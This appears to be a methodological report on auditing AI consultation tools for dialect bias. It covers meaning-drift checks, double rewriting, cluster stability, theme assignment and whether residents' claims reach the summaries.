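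Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. Over a larger collection, the models did better on sentence pairs people had rated nearly equivalent, but still ranked the paraphrase above the negation only 77% of the time. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two long, almost identical sentences about grants raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

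A similarity threshold can let nearly everything through. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a working system's check on whether rewritten instructions kept their meaning. The check caught none of 56 changes of meaning. One of them turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug", and the pair scored 0.96, above the threshold of 0.60. Raising the threshold would have helped little, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99 and the faulty ones between 0.83 and almost 1.

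The check did worst on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", and on changed quantities. In more than four out of five comparisons, it scored a text with one of these faults as closer to the original than a faithful rewrite. Frias attributes this to word overlap, since reversing an instruction may take one word, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly all of them. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same amount of overlap, the two best of nine embedding configurations ranked them correctly in 79–90% of comparisons. So embeddings contain some information about meaning, but a simple threshold doesn't extract it. The test sets were small, one person labelled them, and the texts were short software and clinical instructions.

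Dialect makes the overlap problem worse. A faithful D version changes the spelling of eight of A's 32 words, while a faulty standard version might only change "can't" to "can". An overlap threshold would tend to reject the faithful version and accept the faulty one. It would also remove heavy dialect versions more often than mild ones, leaving the auditor with an easier test.

The check is also circular if the pipeline clusters responses by a similar embedding. The pipeline is likely to put a version in the wrong cluster if the embedding places it far from A. An auditor who rejects that version would remove the unequal treatment that the audit is supposed to find.

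A high similarity score can also hide a change in certainty. Macharla Vasu and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.998 between their cautious rewrites and the original papers, although the rewrites hedged far more often. All six AI reviewers gave the cautious versions significantly lower scores than the originals. The rewrites suited the researchers' purpose, which was to change the tone and keep the scientific claims. But a consultation auditor who wanted every version to be equally firm would have missed the added hedging by checking similarity alone.

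### Checking entailment in both directions

An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another, which is closer to what the auditor needs to know than whether the two are similar. If the original implies the rewritten version, the rewriting added nothing, and if the rewritten version implies the original, nothing was lost. The auditor should report the two results separately, because their average could give a middling score to a version that had lost an entire reason.

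Macharla Vasu and colleagues used AlignScore, a measure of factual consistency, in both directions and averaged the results. Their cautious rewrites scored 0.895 and their confident ones 0.965. Removing hedges and their opposites (words such as "clearly") raised the cautious score to 0.935. So AlignScore was more sensitive to certainty than the embeddings were, but the auditor would still need to read the texts to know whether a low score meant more hedging or a changed fact.

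Using one threshold for all registers is risky. Non-native-style rewrites scored 0.982 and native-style ones 0.963, so a threshold between those values would fail more of the native-style texts. Their lower score might reflect a real change in meaning or only the measure's sensitivity to less common vocabulary.

Entailment models can also fail on unfamiliar writing. In Frias's study, an entailment model ranked the faithful rewrite above the faulty one in 83% of comparisons on the first set of texts, but in only 53% on a separately written set, which is close to chance. Scottish dialect could cause a similar drop. If the entailment model does not recognise "cannae", it may reject a faithful dialect version for the same reason the consultation tool mishandles that version.

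### Comparing claims with a language model

A language model can give a more informative check if it assesses each claim separately. For a night-bus version, the auditor gives the model the seed's three claims and asks whether each is present, missing or changed. The model must also list any claim the version adds and quote the words that support each answer. If the rewriting had dropped the taxi fare, this check would identify the omission directly, whereas an overall similarity score would only fall slightly.

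Priest used a similar method to audit rewritten consumer complaints. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compared originals with rewrites and listed differences in amounts, dates, the order of events, responsibility, negation, certainty, the requested remedy, and events or organisations. They were instructed to ignore style. A difference was "material" if a careful complaints handler could reasonably make a different decision because of it. The sample contained 36 rewrites of each of 40 complaints, and the models were not shown the decisions on the complaints.

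| Result for the rewrites | Share |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a material change | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.2 flagged a material change | 11.7% |
| Either flagged one | 13.2% |
| Both flagged one | 1.8% |

These percentages are weighted to represent all the complaints in the study. Before weighting, the auditors agreed on 84.5% of rewrites, but two auditors flagging at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 82%, because most rewrites received no flag. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16.

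Both auditors still caught at least 98% of the changes that Priest had introduced deliberately. Those changes were large, either adding a documented bank error with a financial loss or blaming the writer for the problem. The result shows that the auditors could recognise an obvious change, but not that they could reliably find a small accidental one. Priest did not have people check the rewrites, so it is unclear which auditor was closer to the true rate, and Priest notes that this rate may fall outside the range of 1.8% to 13.2%.

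Rewrites that passed the checks still received inconsistent decisions. Priest kept those that neither auditor had flagged and whose dollar amounts matched the original, on average 30 of the 36 per complaint. GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two of these rewrites of the same complaint 4.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% for all rewrites of the same complaints. Factual changes that the auditors noticed therefore explain little of that model's instability. For the other system in this test, the rates were 3.0% and 3.3%, but they were too uncertain to rule out a substantial contribution from such changes.

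Priest also found that flag rates differed little between the groups whose writing the rewrites imitated. The largest difference, between older and younger styles, was about three percentage points. A difference of that size still deserves attention when the register effect is small, and in Priest's main test every gap in monetary remedies was within half a percentage point. Removing the flagged rewrites left the gaps between groups essentially unchanged, although 40 complaints were too few to measure those gaps precisely.

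A consultation auditor can apply this by testing the checker on smaller faults. The auditor could take 20 faithful A versions and 20 faithful D versions, then plant one fault in each, such as a missing reason, "ten" for "two" or an extra "maybe". If the checker finds 19 of the faults in the standard English versions (A) but only 14 in the dialect versions (D), it will underestimate drift in D. The test should also include unaltered faithful versions, because a checker that flags everything would find every fault. The checking model should be different from both the rewriting model and the model under audit, because the same model might repeat its own misunderstandings.

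### What blind readers can and cannot catch

People who know the dialect can better judge whether "cannae afford" has kept its meaning, but if they see the list of claims first, they may read a missing claim into the text. It is safer to have one reader see only the version and write down, in standard English, what the resident wants, every reason given, any numbers, and how certain the resident sounds. A second person, who doesn't know which register the reader saw, then compares these notes with the seed and decides whether the opinion has changed.

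A reader taking notes may turn "maybe cannae afford" into "can't afford", or add a reason that seems obvious but that the text doesn't give. These mistakes are easier to find if two people read each version independently and someone rechecks the text whenever they disagree. At two minutes a reading, one reader would need a little over eight hours to read all five versions of 50 seeds.

An affordable way to check all 1,000 versions is to have a language model compare their claims, then have people read every version it flags and a random sample of those it passes in each register. Reading only the flagged versions would correct false alarms but wouldn't reveal what the model had missed.

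### Rewriting twice so that artefacts cancel

A rewriting model can make changes it wasn't asked to make, and these can distort a comparison with the original text. GPT-4o, for example, tends to correct typing errors. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to remove this distortion from an average without identifying the unrequested changes. The paper studied reward models, which score chatbot answers during training, but the procedure can be applied to a consultation.

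Suppose a resident's original response is in standard English. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Ask a model to rewrite the original in dialect and change nothing else.
2. Ask the same model to rewrite that dialect text in standard English and change nothing else.
3. Run both rewrites through the pipeline and subtract the result for the standard text from the result for the dialect text.

The auditor compares only the two rewrites, not the original. If a response began in dialect, the auditor rewrites it in standard English and then rewrites that version back into dialect. The average difference between the two rewrites, taken over all the responses, is the estimated effect of dialect.

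An example from Reber and colleagues shows how the cancellation works. They tested whether a reward model's score for a film review depended on the review starting with a vowel, which it should not. A review beginning "It wsa great", full of typing errors, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two texts would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to start with "It", the errors stayed corrected and the score remained −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

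In a larger test, the researchers added more and more typing errors to reviews that started with a vowel. Comparing the originals with their rewrites showed a growing false penalty, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

The proof's main assumption is that unwanted changes follow the same pattern in both directions. Correcting typing errors, for example, meets this assumption if the model does it equally often when writing dialect and when writing standard English. The proof also assumes that these changes add the same amount to the outcome in either register. Reber and colleagues present these as conditions that guarantee the method works, not as facts about every rewriting model.

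Register swaps can break both assumptions. Unlike corrected spelling, lost reasons accumulate. Suppose that rewriting 200 standard originals into dialect loses the reason in 20 of them. Rewriting those 20 back into standard English cannot restore the reason, because the text given to the model no longer contains it. If the second rewrite also loses the reason in 4% of the remaining 180 texts, about seven, then 20 dialect texts and about 27 standard ones lack it. With the same 30-point drop in inclusion as before, drift now makes dialect look about 1 percentage point better than standard English. This error is smaller than a false penalty of 3 points, but it could still hide a small real penalty.

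The assumption about the outcome fails if tidying a text helps one register more than the other. A tool might process dialect correctly in a well-ordered sentence but not in a rambling one. If the rewriting model tidies every response, double rewriting will cancel the average benefit of tidiness, but the audit will still miss the penalty on rambling dialect.

Writing A and D from one list of claims has the same advantage and keeps the seed available for checking. Double rewriting is most useful as a second estimate on real responses, where no one has written out the claims. It corrects only the average, so it cannot identify which pairs have drifted. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of the rewrites still depends on reading them.

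### What to do with versions that fail

Repairing a version that has lost a claim is better than excluding it. The person making the repair should restore the claim with the smallest possible edit, keep the register, and send the version through the same checks again. Every register should get the same number of attempts, because unlimited retries for D would select dialect versions that the checking model happens to interpret correctly.

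The auditor should not replace a failed version with the original text. Doan and colleagues' program does this, which is sensible for producing usable training data, but in an audit it would mean comparing standard English with itself. If 10% of D versions reverted to standard English, a real dialect effect of −10 percentage points would be measured as about −9.

If the auditor cannot repair a version, they should drop that seed from both sides of the comparison. Dropping only the D version would leave a difficult opinion in A's average but not in D's. Even dropping both can bias the sample, because opinions with several reasons are more likely to lose one in rewriting, and the consultation tool may also handle those opinions less well.

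| Type of opinion | Dialect effect | Seeds before exclusion | Seeds after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reason | −5 points | 140 | 130 |
| Several reasons | −20 points | 60 | 30 |
| Average effect | | −9.5 points | −7.8 points |

The estimated penalty is smaller even though the tool has not changed and every remaining version is faithful. The auditor should therefore compare the excluded seeds with the rest by number of reasons, length and subject. If several kinds of opinion have mostly disappeared, the result applies only to those that remain. Reweighting the remaining seeds to match the original mixture would restore the average in this example, but only because the effect is the same for every opinion of a given type.

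For each register, the report should give the number of versions checked, flagged, repaired and excluded, broken down by kind of drift. It should also give the register effect both for all versions as first written and for those that passed after repair. A large difference between the two would suggest that drift or exclusion is affecting the result.

The auditor can then use the drift formula to estimate how much of an observed gap the remaining faults might explain. To measure the effect of a lost reason, the auditor deliberately deletes it from some A versions and runs them through the pipeline. If this lowers inclusion by 30 percentage points, and blind readers find lost reasons in 5 of 50 D versions and 1 of 50 A versions, the eight-point difference in drift would account for a gap of about 2.4 points. An observed gap of 3 points would then be weak evidence of bias, while a gap of 12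 points would be hard to attribute to lost reasons alone. With only 50 readings, though, the true rate of loss in D could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%, so an auditor who expects a small register effect needs people to read many more versions.

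## Measuring changes in clusters and themes

Versions of an opinion that make the same claims should receive the same themes. The way to test this depends on how the tool finds themes. Some tools cluster embeddings, while Consult and CAT use a language model to write the themes.

The experiments on embeddings and clustering described here used court summaries, social media posts, survey answers and literary texts. None reworded consultation responses, so they help to explain how wording can change where a response is placed, but not how often this happens in a consultation.

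### How wording moves an embedding

An embedding represents a text's style as well as its topic, so clustering can group texts by either. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, clustered summaries of US congressional bills together with newspaper articles, all with labels for 21 policy topics. They measured the match between clusters and topics with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. With MiniLM, the default embedding model in the clustering package BERTopic, the index was only 0.15. It rose to 0.27 when the researchers removed the part of the embeddings that predicted whether a text was a bill or an article.

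The effect can be stronger across languages. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) clustered summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. The clusters matched the languages so closely that using them to remove language information from the embeddings worked as well as using the true language labels.

A change of language is much larger than a change from "don't" to "dinnae". *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) comes closer to a register swap. Three language models rewrote 96 accounts of the same Paris bus journey in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. On a map of one model's embeddings, the three sets of rewrites overlapped only partly, and those imitating Céline's colloquial style stood out most. The rewrites may also have changed details of the journey, so style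 may not explain all of the separation.

Dialect seems to move embeddings less. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used the EmbeddingGemma model to compare standard English with rule-based versions in five dialects. The average cosine similarity was above 0.98 for every dialect. It was 0.92 between tweets in African American English and their standard English rewrites, and 0.41 between unrelated texts.

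These figures are reassuring, but they don't show that a dialect response would stay in its cluster. Replies to one consultation question are all about the same subject, so they probably resemble each other much more than unrelated texts do, and a small shift could put one in a different cluster. The rules also change grammar more than spelling, so a text full of words like "cannae" might shift further. When Yang randomly deleted characters from the standard tweets, each with a 15% probability, similarity to the original fell to 0.84.

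Spelling matters partly because it changes the tokens, the pieces into which a model splits words. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) gives the example of "doing", which may be one token, while "doin" may become "do" and "in". The model then has to process the word as two pieces that usually mean something else. Yang found that the African American English tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word than their rewrites, but the rule-based Indian and Singaporean versions needed fewer tokens than standard English.

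Tokens are also only part of the explanation. Yang made nine language models read reasoning problems one character at a time, which removed the difference in how words were split. The accuracy gap between standard and African American English widened in five models and narrowed in four. This suggests that an auditor cannot predict a tool's errors just by counting tokens, although the test did not involve embeddings.

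### Why length matters

Short answers, such as "Income", give an embedding model less information about the topic, and including the survey question can help. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic*, Jiang, Liu and Fisher (2026) analysed 14,238 answers from US childcare providers about their families' biggest challenges. More than a third had five words or fewer. Adding the survey question to each answer before embedding it raised the coherence of BERTopic's topics from 0.09 to 0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1.

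The same study includes the closest available test of fluency. The researchers ran BERTopic before and after correcting 1,163 typing errors, and 27 of 30 topics kept at least four of their five main words. This is weak evidence that errors are harmless, because the text had only about one error per 190 words. A topic's main words can also stay the same while individual answers move between topics. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) reports that BERTopic's output may not change even when its clusters do.

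Length can also affect how similar the embeddings of different comments are. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With the BGE embedding model, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.45 at 10 words to 0.61 at 150. It rose from 0.90 to 0.97 with DeBERTa but stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 with mpnet. Liu and Shu attribute the increases to length alone, but cutting a comment to 10 words also removes most of its content, so the experiment does not separate length from content as well as version S of the night-bus opinion does.

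Other researchers doubt that length itself is the cause. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that the effect may come from how models combine the parts of a text and from changes of meaning within it. If so, the embedding of a long response that repeats one point should shift less than that of one that covers several subjects. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no strong correlation between relative length and any single dimension of its embeddings in 4,410 examples. Since models differ this much, an auditor should test the one the tool uses.

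The position of extra words also matters. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) found that adding irrelevant text or removing text at the start of a document reduced similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than doing so at the end. The long version of the night-bus opinion begins "I am writing to you about the night bus". If this version changes cluster, the auditor can move the padding to the end to check whether its position caused the change.

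### Adding versions to fixed clusters

For a tool that uses embeddings, the simplest test keeps the clusters fixed and records where each version lands:

1. Embed all 2,000 responses as residents wrote them, cluster them, and save the model, its settings and the cluster centres.
2. Embed the 1,000 versions with the same model. If the tool reduces the embeddings to fewer dimensions, apply the saved reduction without refitting it.
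3. Assign each version by the tool's own rule. In k-means, a common clustering method, this means choosing the nearest centre. BERTopic normally looks for dense groups and can also mark a text as an outlier.
4. Record each version's cluster, its distance from the centre of A's cluster, and whether it is an outlier.

To test whether clusters match dialects, *IDIOLEX* (2026) similarly fits k-means to one set of sentences and applies it unchanged to another. Fitting the clusters to the residents' original responses makes the audit fairer, because clusters formed partly from the A versions would fit those versions better than B or D.

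The auditor can then calculate three results for dialect:

sharing rate = number of opinions whose A and D versions are in the same cluster / number of opinions

change in distance for opinion i = distance from D_i to the centre of A_i's cluster − distance from A_i to that centre

change in outliers = share of D versions marked as outliers − share of A versions marked as outliers

The same calculations for B show how much ordinary rewording matters. The change in distance can reveal movement too small to change a response's cluster. If D versions are on average 0.06 further from the centre than A versions, and B versions only 0.01 further, dialect is pushing responses towards the edge of their clusters, even if few have changed cluster.

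For version S, the auditor can adapt a length check from Liu and Shu, who replaced each comment with a random one of similar length. The replacements reproduced 81% of an apparent difference between conservative and liberal users over time, so most of that difference came from comment length. In the night-bus audit, the auditor replaces each A version with a random 32-word response and each S version with a random 18-word response. If the random responses show the same difference in distance from the centre, the model probably moves short texts in general, whatever opinion they express.

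The auditor should use the tool's own embeddings for these distances. Liu and Shu found that one common adjustment, subtracting the average embedding and rescaling the result, could reverse a real effect. In an experiment, stories written with an idea from AI were more alike than the others, but the adjustment made them appear more varied.

The auditor should also compare outlier shares, because BERTopic often leaves many texts without a topic. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, it left out between 27% and 41% of the answers, depending on the settings. In *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (2025), it left out about 42% of tweets. If A and D are both outliers, they have the same label but no shared theme, so the auditor should count such pairs separately.

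### The night-bus calculation

Suppose the tool places every A version in a cluster and treats each cluster as a theme. Versions A and B share a theme for 184 of the 200 opinions, and versions A and D share one for 168.

| Comparison | Same theme | Different theme | Second version is an outlier | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 184 | 10 | 6 | 16 of 200, or 8% |
| A and D | 168 | 12 | 20 | 32 of 200, or 16% |

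A report that gave only the 16% would seem to show that dialect had moved 32 opinions. But rewording in standard English moves 16, so the increase associated with dialect is 8 percentage points:

(32 − 16) / 200 = 0.08

Most of that increase comes from outliers. D has 14 more outliers than B, but only two more opinions that move to a different theme. The council should therefore investigate why the tool leaves dialect responses out, since it rarely groups them with responses on another subject.

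The subtraction gives the size of the increase but doesn't identify the opinions affected. Suppose 10 opinions move in both B and D, 6 move only in B, and 22 move only in D. The 10 probably lie near a boundary, where almost any rewording could move them, so the auditor should start by reading the 22 that move only in D.

The 8% also depends on how heavily B rewords A. In the example set, D keeps A's sentence structure and changes eight words, while B rearranges the second sentence. If B rewords A as heavily in the other sets, the comparison could underestimate the effect of dialect, because B would move more often than a lighter rewording would. Testing a second standard English paraphrase that changes about eight words would show how much the amount of rewording affects the result.

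A move can be an improvement. For example, version A might be in a vague cluster about "buses" and version D in the correct one about shift workers. The auditor knows which claims each seed contains, so they can also count how often each version lands in a cluster that fits its claims.

### Clustering the responses again

To test whether a change of register alters the themes themselves, the auditor needs to make a claim-wide or group swap and cluster the responses again, because fixed clusters cannot show this. In the night-bus audit, the auditor clusters all 2,000 responses with the 40 about hospital cleaners in version A, then clusters them again with those 40 in version D.

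Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the responses in cluster 3 of the first run may be in cluster 11 of the second. Comparing the numbers directly would make almost every response appear to have moved. To match the clusters, the auditor takes the 1,960 responses whose wording stayed the same and counts how many each first-run cluster shares with each second-run cluster. They then pair the clusters so that the total overlap is as large as possible. The auditor leaves the 40 reworded responses out of the matching because the audit is meant to measure their movement. If a cluster splits in two, the auditor should report the split as well as the best match.

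The adjusted Rand index doesn't require matching, because it uses pairs of responses:

ARI = (T − E) / (M − E)

T is the number of pairs that are together in both runs, P1 is the number together in the first run, P2 is the number together in the second, and P is the total number of pairs. The overlap expected by chance is E = P1 × P2 / P, and M = (P1 + P2) / 2.

The index summarises the whole consultation, so it can stay high despite a serious change in a small group. Suppose the first run has 20 clusters of 100, one of which contains the 40 responses about cleaners. In the second run, those 40 form their own cluster and nothing else changes. P is 1,999,000, P1 is 99,000, and P2 and T are both 96,600. The index is therefore 0.99, indicating almost perfect stability, even though all 40 dialect responses have left their original group. The auditor should therefore also report the sharing rate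 for the reworded responses, using the matched clusters.

Clusters can change between runs even when the wording stays the same. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) ran several methods three times each on 12,747 posts about QAnon and compared the runs. The adjusted Rand index was 0.87 for BERTopic, 0.53 for a method using GPT-4o-mini, and 0.14 for LDA, an older method based on word counts. An index of 0.85 between the A and D runs would therefore be little evidence that rewording had an effect if repeated A runs also scored about 0.85.

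Stable clusters can still be wrong. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested LDA on artificial data with known topics and found that repeated runs generally agreed more closely with each other than with the true topics. A tool could likewise put dialect responses in the wrong cluster every time.

### Clustering by register or by opinion

If the dialect responses form their own cluster, the cause could be their shared spelling or a shared argument. The auditor can tell which by clustering texts in which every argument appears in both registers. Suppose 100 seeds concern hospital cleaners and another 100 concern safety at night, and the auditor clusters their A and D versions together. The table shows two possible results.

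| Basis of the clusters | First cluster | Second cluster | ARI with argument | ARI with register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Cleaners: 95 A, 90 D. Safety: 5 A, 10 D | Cleaners: 5 A, 10 D. Safety: 95 A, 90 D | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Register | Cleaners: 90 A, 10 D. Safety: 90 A, 10 D | Cleaners: 10 A, 90 D. Safety: 10 A, 90 D | 0.00 | 0.64 |

Here the index measures how closely the clusters match known labels, first for argument and then for register. If the clusters match the register labels more closely, a summary based on them might describe one theme as "informal comments" and merge two unrelated arguments.

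To check individual texts, the auditor finds each D version's nearest neighbour, which is the most similar of all the other texts. Meaning affects similarity more than register does if the neighbour is usually the A version of the same opinion, and register affects it more if the neighbour is usually another dialect text with a different argument. Fan and colleagues used this kind of search to match documents across languages. In one test, the correct match came first 18% of the time, and 83% of the time after they removed information about which language each text was in from the embeddings.

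Testing whether software can detect dialect in the embeddings is less useful, because a tool may retain information about dialect and still group responses by their arguments. Kiepura and colleagues found that search and clustering could improve substantially even when a classifier could still identify a text's source or language.

The mixed test also uses dialect for half of its texts, a share that few consultations would receive. Users of density-based methods often set a minimum cluster size, which was 500 in the tweet study that left 42% unclustered. If only 40 of 2,000 responses were in dialect and the minimum was 50, those 40 could not form their own theme and might become outliers instead. The auditor should repeat the test with the number of dialect responses the council expects.

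### Whether a model still writes the theme

When a language model writes the themes, it may leave an argument off the list, or include it but fail to assign it to a response that makes it. The auditor should measure these errors separately, because improving one step may not fix the other. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI email assistants, found that dialect still reduced performance when the assistant was given the right information. The study used dialect features at the highest possible density, so the size of the effect may not apply to ordinary writing.

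To test the list, the auditor runs theme generation several times with the 40 responses about cleaners in each register. The auditor needs several runs because themes vary by chance from one run to the next. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) ran each of three models six times on one interview transcript. The six themes that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced most consistently each appeared in three to five of the six runs (50–83%). The absence of "needs of shift workers" from one D run could therefore easily be chance. If the theme appears in eight of ten A runs, eight of ten B runs and four of ten D runs, dialect is a more likely explanation.

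The auditor also has to decide what counts as the same theme. "Cost of taxis" might reappear as "affordable ways home", or become part of a broader theme about shift workers. *Position* (2025), a paper on clinical interviews, notes that themes often don't match one to one. It proposes reporting coverage, the share of reference themes with a sufficiently similar match, and novelty, the share of themes in the new list without one. In a register-swap audit, the reference themes are those from the A runs. *LLM-TA* (2025) uses a measure like coverage called the hit rate. Both papers use embeddings to find similar themes, but embeddings can rate opposites as similar, so a person should check the matches without knowing which register produced each list.

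Comparing the theme lists from two runs cannot show whether either list is right. DSIT tested Consult's theme generation on invented responses whose themes it already knew. A register-swap audit can do the same because every seed comes with a list of claims.

### Whether each response keeps its themes

The second test maps all five versions of each opinion to a fixed list of themes, such as one that officials have approved. Consult can assign any number of themes to a response, including none, so the auditor has to choose how to compare two sets of themes. Suppose A receives "keep the service", "needs of shift workers" and "cost of taxis", and D receives only the first two.

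| Measure | Result for A and D | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least one theme in common | Yes | Ignores the lost reason |
| Exactly the same themes | No | Treats one lost theme like the loss of all three |
| Themes in common divided by all themes in either set | 2/3 | Does not identify the lost theme |

The first measure is especially misleading when nearly everyone makes the same demand. Suppose 60 seeds mention taxi fares and the tool assigns "keep the service" to every version of them. By that measure, A and D agree 100% of the time. But if the tool assigns "cost of taxis" to 54 A versions, 53 B versions and only 42 D versions, it is missing one of the main reasons more often when people write in dialect. The auditor should report each theme separately, including any the tool adds that the seed's claims don't support.

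For Consult, the auditor should also compare the agreement and disagreement labels, since a wrong label can affect theme generation too. In DSIT's early evaluation, these labels matched a senior policy adviser's about 85% of the time. Consult gives a reason for each theme it assigns. Comparing the reasons for A and D may suggest which words caused a problem, although a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of how it reached its answer.

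CAT's majority vote can hide wording effects that are too small to change the final themes. If five out of five runs assign "cost of taxis" to version A but only three assign it to version D, both versions keep the theme, although one more missed vote would remove it from D. An auditor with access to the individual runs should record each theme's share of the votes as well as the final result.

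## Measuring whether the opinion reaches the summary

A tool can assign the theme "cost of taxis" to a response and still leave taxi fares out of the summary. Many people will read only the summary, so an audit needs to measure inclusion, meaning whether a claim in a response appears in the summary. The most relevant experiment used comments sent to US federal agencies, but its models summarised each comment separately. Evidence on summaries of many texts comes from tweets, parliamentary debates and opinions written for research.

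### Judging one claim at a time

The auditor takes the seed's list of claims and looks for each one in the summary. For the claim that the hospital cleaners can't afford a taxi home, the verdicts might be:

| Verdict | Meaning | Sentence in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | A reader would learn the claim | Hospital cleaners on late shifts cannot afford taxis home. |
| Blurred | The subject appears, but an essential part is missing | Respondents mentioned the cost of travelling at night. |
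| Reversed | A reader would learn the opposite | Hospital cleaners could take taxis home instead. |
| Absent | Nothing in the summary expresses the claim | Respondents valued the night bus. |

The auditor should decide in advance which parts of a claim are essential, so that judges know, for example, whether "low-paid night staff" is close enough to "hospital cleaners".

Each judge sees the summary and a standard English list of the claims, but not the response or its register. They copy out the sentence that supports their verdict, which makes disagreements easier to settle. If the summary quotes "cannae afford", the judge can guess which version of the response was used, so the auditor should put such quotations into standard English before the judge sees them.

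The share of claims that reach the summary is a form of recall. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes a similar measure for the arguments in a debate, but leaves matching the arguments to future work. It treats recall as less important than precision, because any summary has to leave something out. These omissions are less of a problem in an audit, because it compares recall between registers. A summary may reasonably omit half the claims, but it should not omit more when residents write in dialect.

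A language model can judge claims more cheaply than people can. *Information Satisfaction* (2026), a paper on evaluating summaries for particular readers, includes a prompt for checking whether a summary covers a piece of information, even in different words. The prompt allows only two answers, "covered" and "not covered". An auditor would need to add the other verdicts, because a model limited to these two could count a blurred claim as covered.

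The auditor should also check the model judge against human annotators. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary, a model judge was stricter than human annotators, giving a coverage figure of 0.33 against their 0.41–0.47. Such strictness can distort a comparison between registers. If dialect responses are more often summarised in vague sentences, a judge that marks vaguely stated claims as absent will overstate how many dialect claims the summary omits.

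Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of opinion summaries with people's ratings in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* The correlations never exceeded 0.4 for general-purpose models and reached about 0.48 for a smaller model trained on human ratings. Some disagreement was inevitable, because each person rated how well the summary represented their own view and nobody else rated the same item. Checking whether a summary contains a specific claim should be easier, but the auditor still needs human judgments on a sample from each register.

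### When embedding coverage disagrees

Mahajan's embedding-based coverage score needs no judges, but it depends partly on how the response is worded. An auditor can avoid this dependence by comparing every summary with the standard English wording of the claim, whichever version went into the tool.

That does not solve the problem of meaning. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) gives an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. The paper scores four summaries with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words.

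| Summary | Score for the whole summary | Average score by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views reversed | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo omitted | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The score for the whole summary ranks the fair paraphrase last. Comparing each speaker's contribution separately ranks the paraphrase slightly above the two faulty summaries.

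Similarity can therefore be high even when a summary reverses a claim or omits part of a response. "Hospital cleaners finish at two and need the night bus" closely resembles version A but omits the taxi fare. Similarity can also be low because the summary rewords the claim, or because the claim takes up only a few words of a long sentence listing several reasons.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested how well automatic methods detect omissions. It used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with one summary in each pair containing a particular fact and the other leaving it out. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that a method gives a higher omission score to a summary without the fact than to one with it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A check based on the density of embeddings scored 0.501. The best method that used only the texts, an entailment model applied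 to the single fact, scored 0.640.

Repeatedly asking a language model whether the summary had omitted anything scored 0.552. That model was fairly small, and several of the methods were simplified versions of published ones, so a stronger judge might do much better. Still, the results are a reason to test any automatic judge before using it, even one that checks claims individually.

The researchers' own method changes the fact in the source and measures how much less probable the same summary becomes. It scored 0.764–0.825 across four models, but only about 0.6 after they subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the fact. Because a register-swap audit rewords opinions on purpose, a score that changes with paraphrasing is unsuitable for it.

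### Errors in comments to US federal agencies

Kim and colleagues came closest to a register swap with summaries of real public comments. They selected 182 of 9,438 comments on two proposals, 102 about the Department of the Interior's environmental review rules and 80 about the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to repeal greenhouse gas standards. They removed personal details, then added one of 16 names and one of two occupations to each comment. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta produced over 106,000 summaries of the comments.

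Kim and colleagues measured fidelity mainly by the cosine similarity between each summary and the original comment. They also measured each summary's tone, length and reading level.

The error test used the 94 comments in the lower half for rated writing quality. Each appeared with and without 2–2.5 added errors per 100 words. The errors changed similarity by less than 0.01 standard deviations on average. Tone and reading level barely changed either. The effect on length was statistically significant but only 0.014 standard deviations.

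Kim and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations fit the data. For similarity, it was about 40 to 1 in favour of errors having no effect. However, the calculation treats 48,064 summaries of 94 comments as separate observations. With 94 as the sample size, the same formula gives less than 2 to 1. The tiny measured effect is better evidence that a few errors did little on average.

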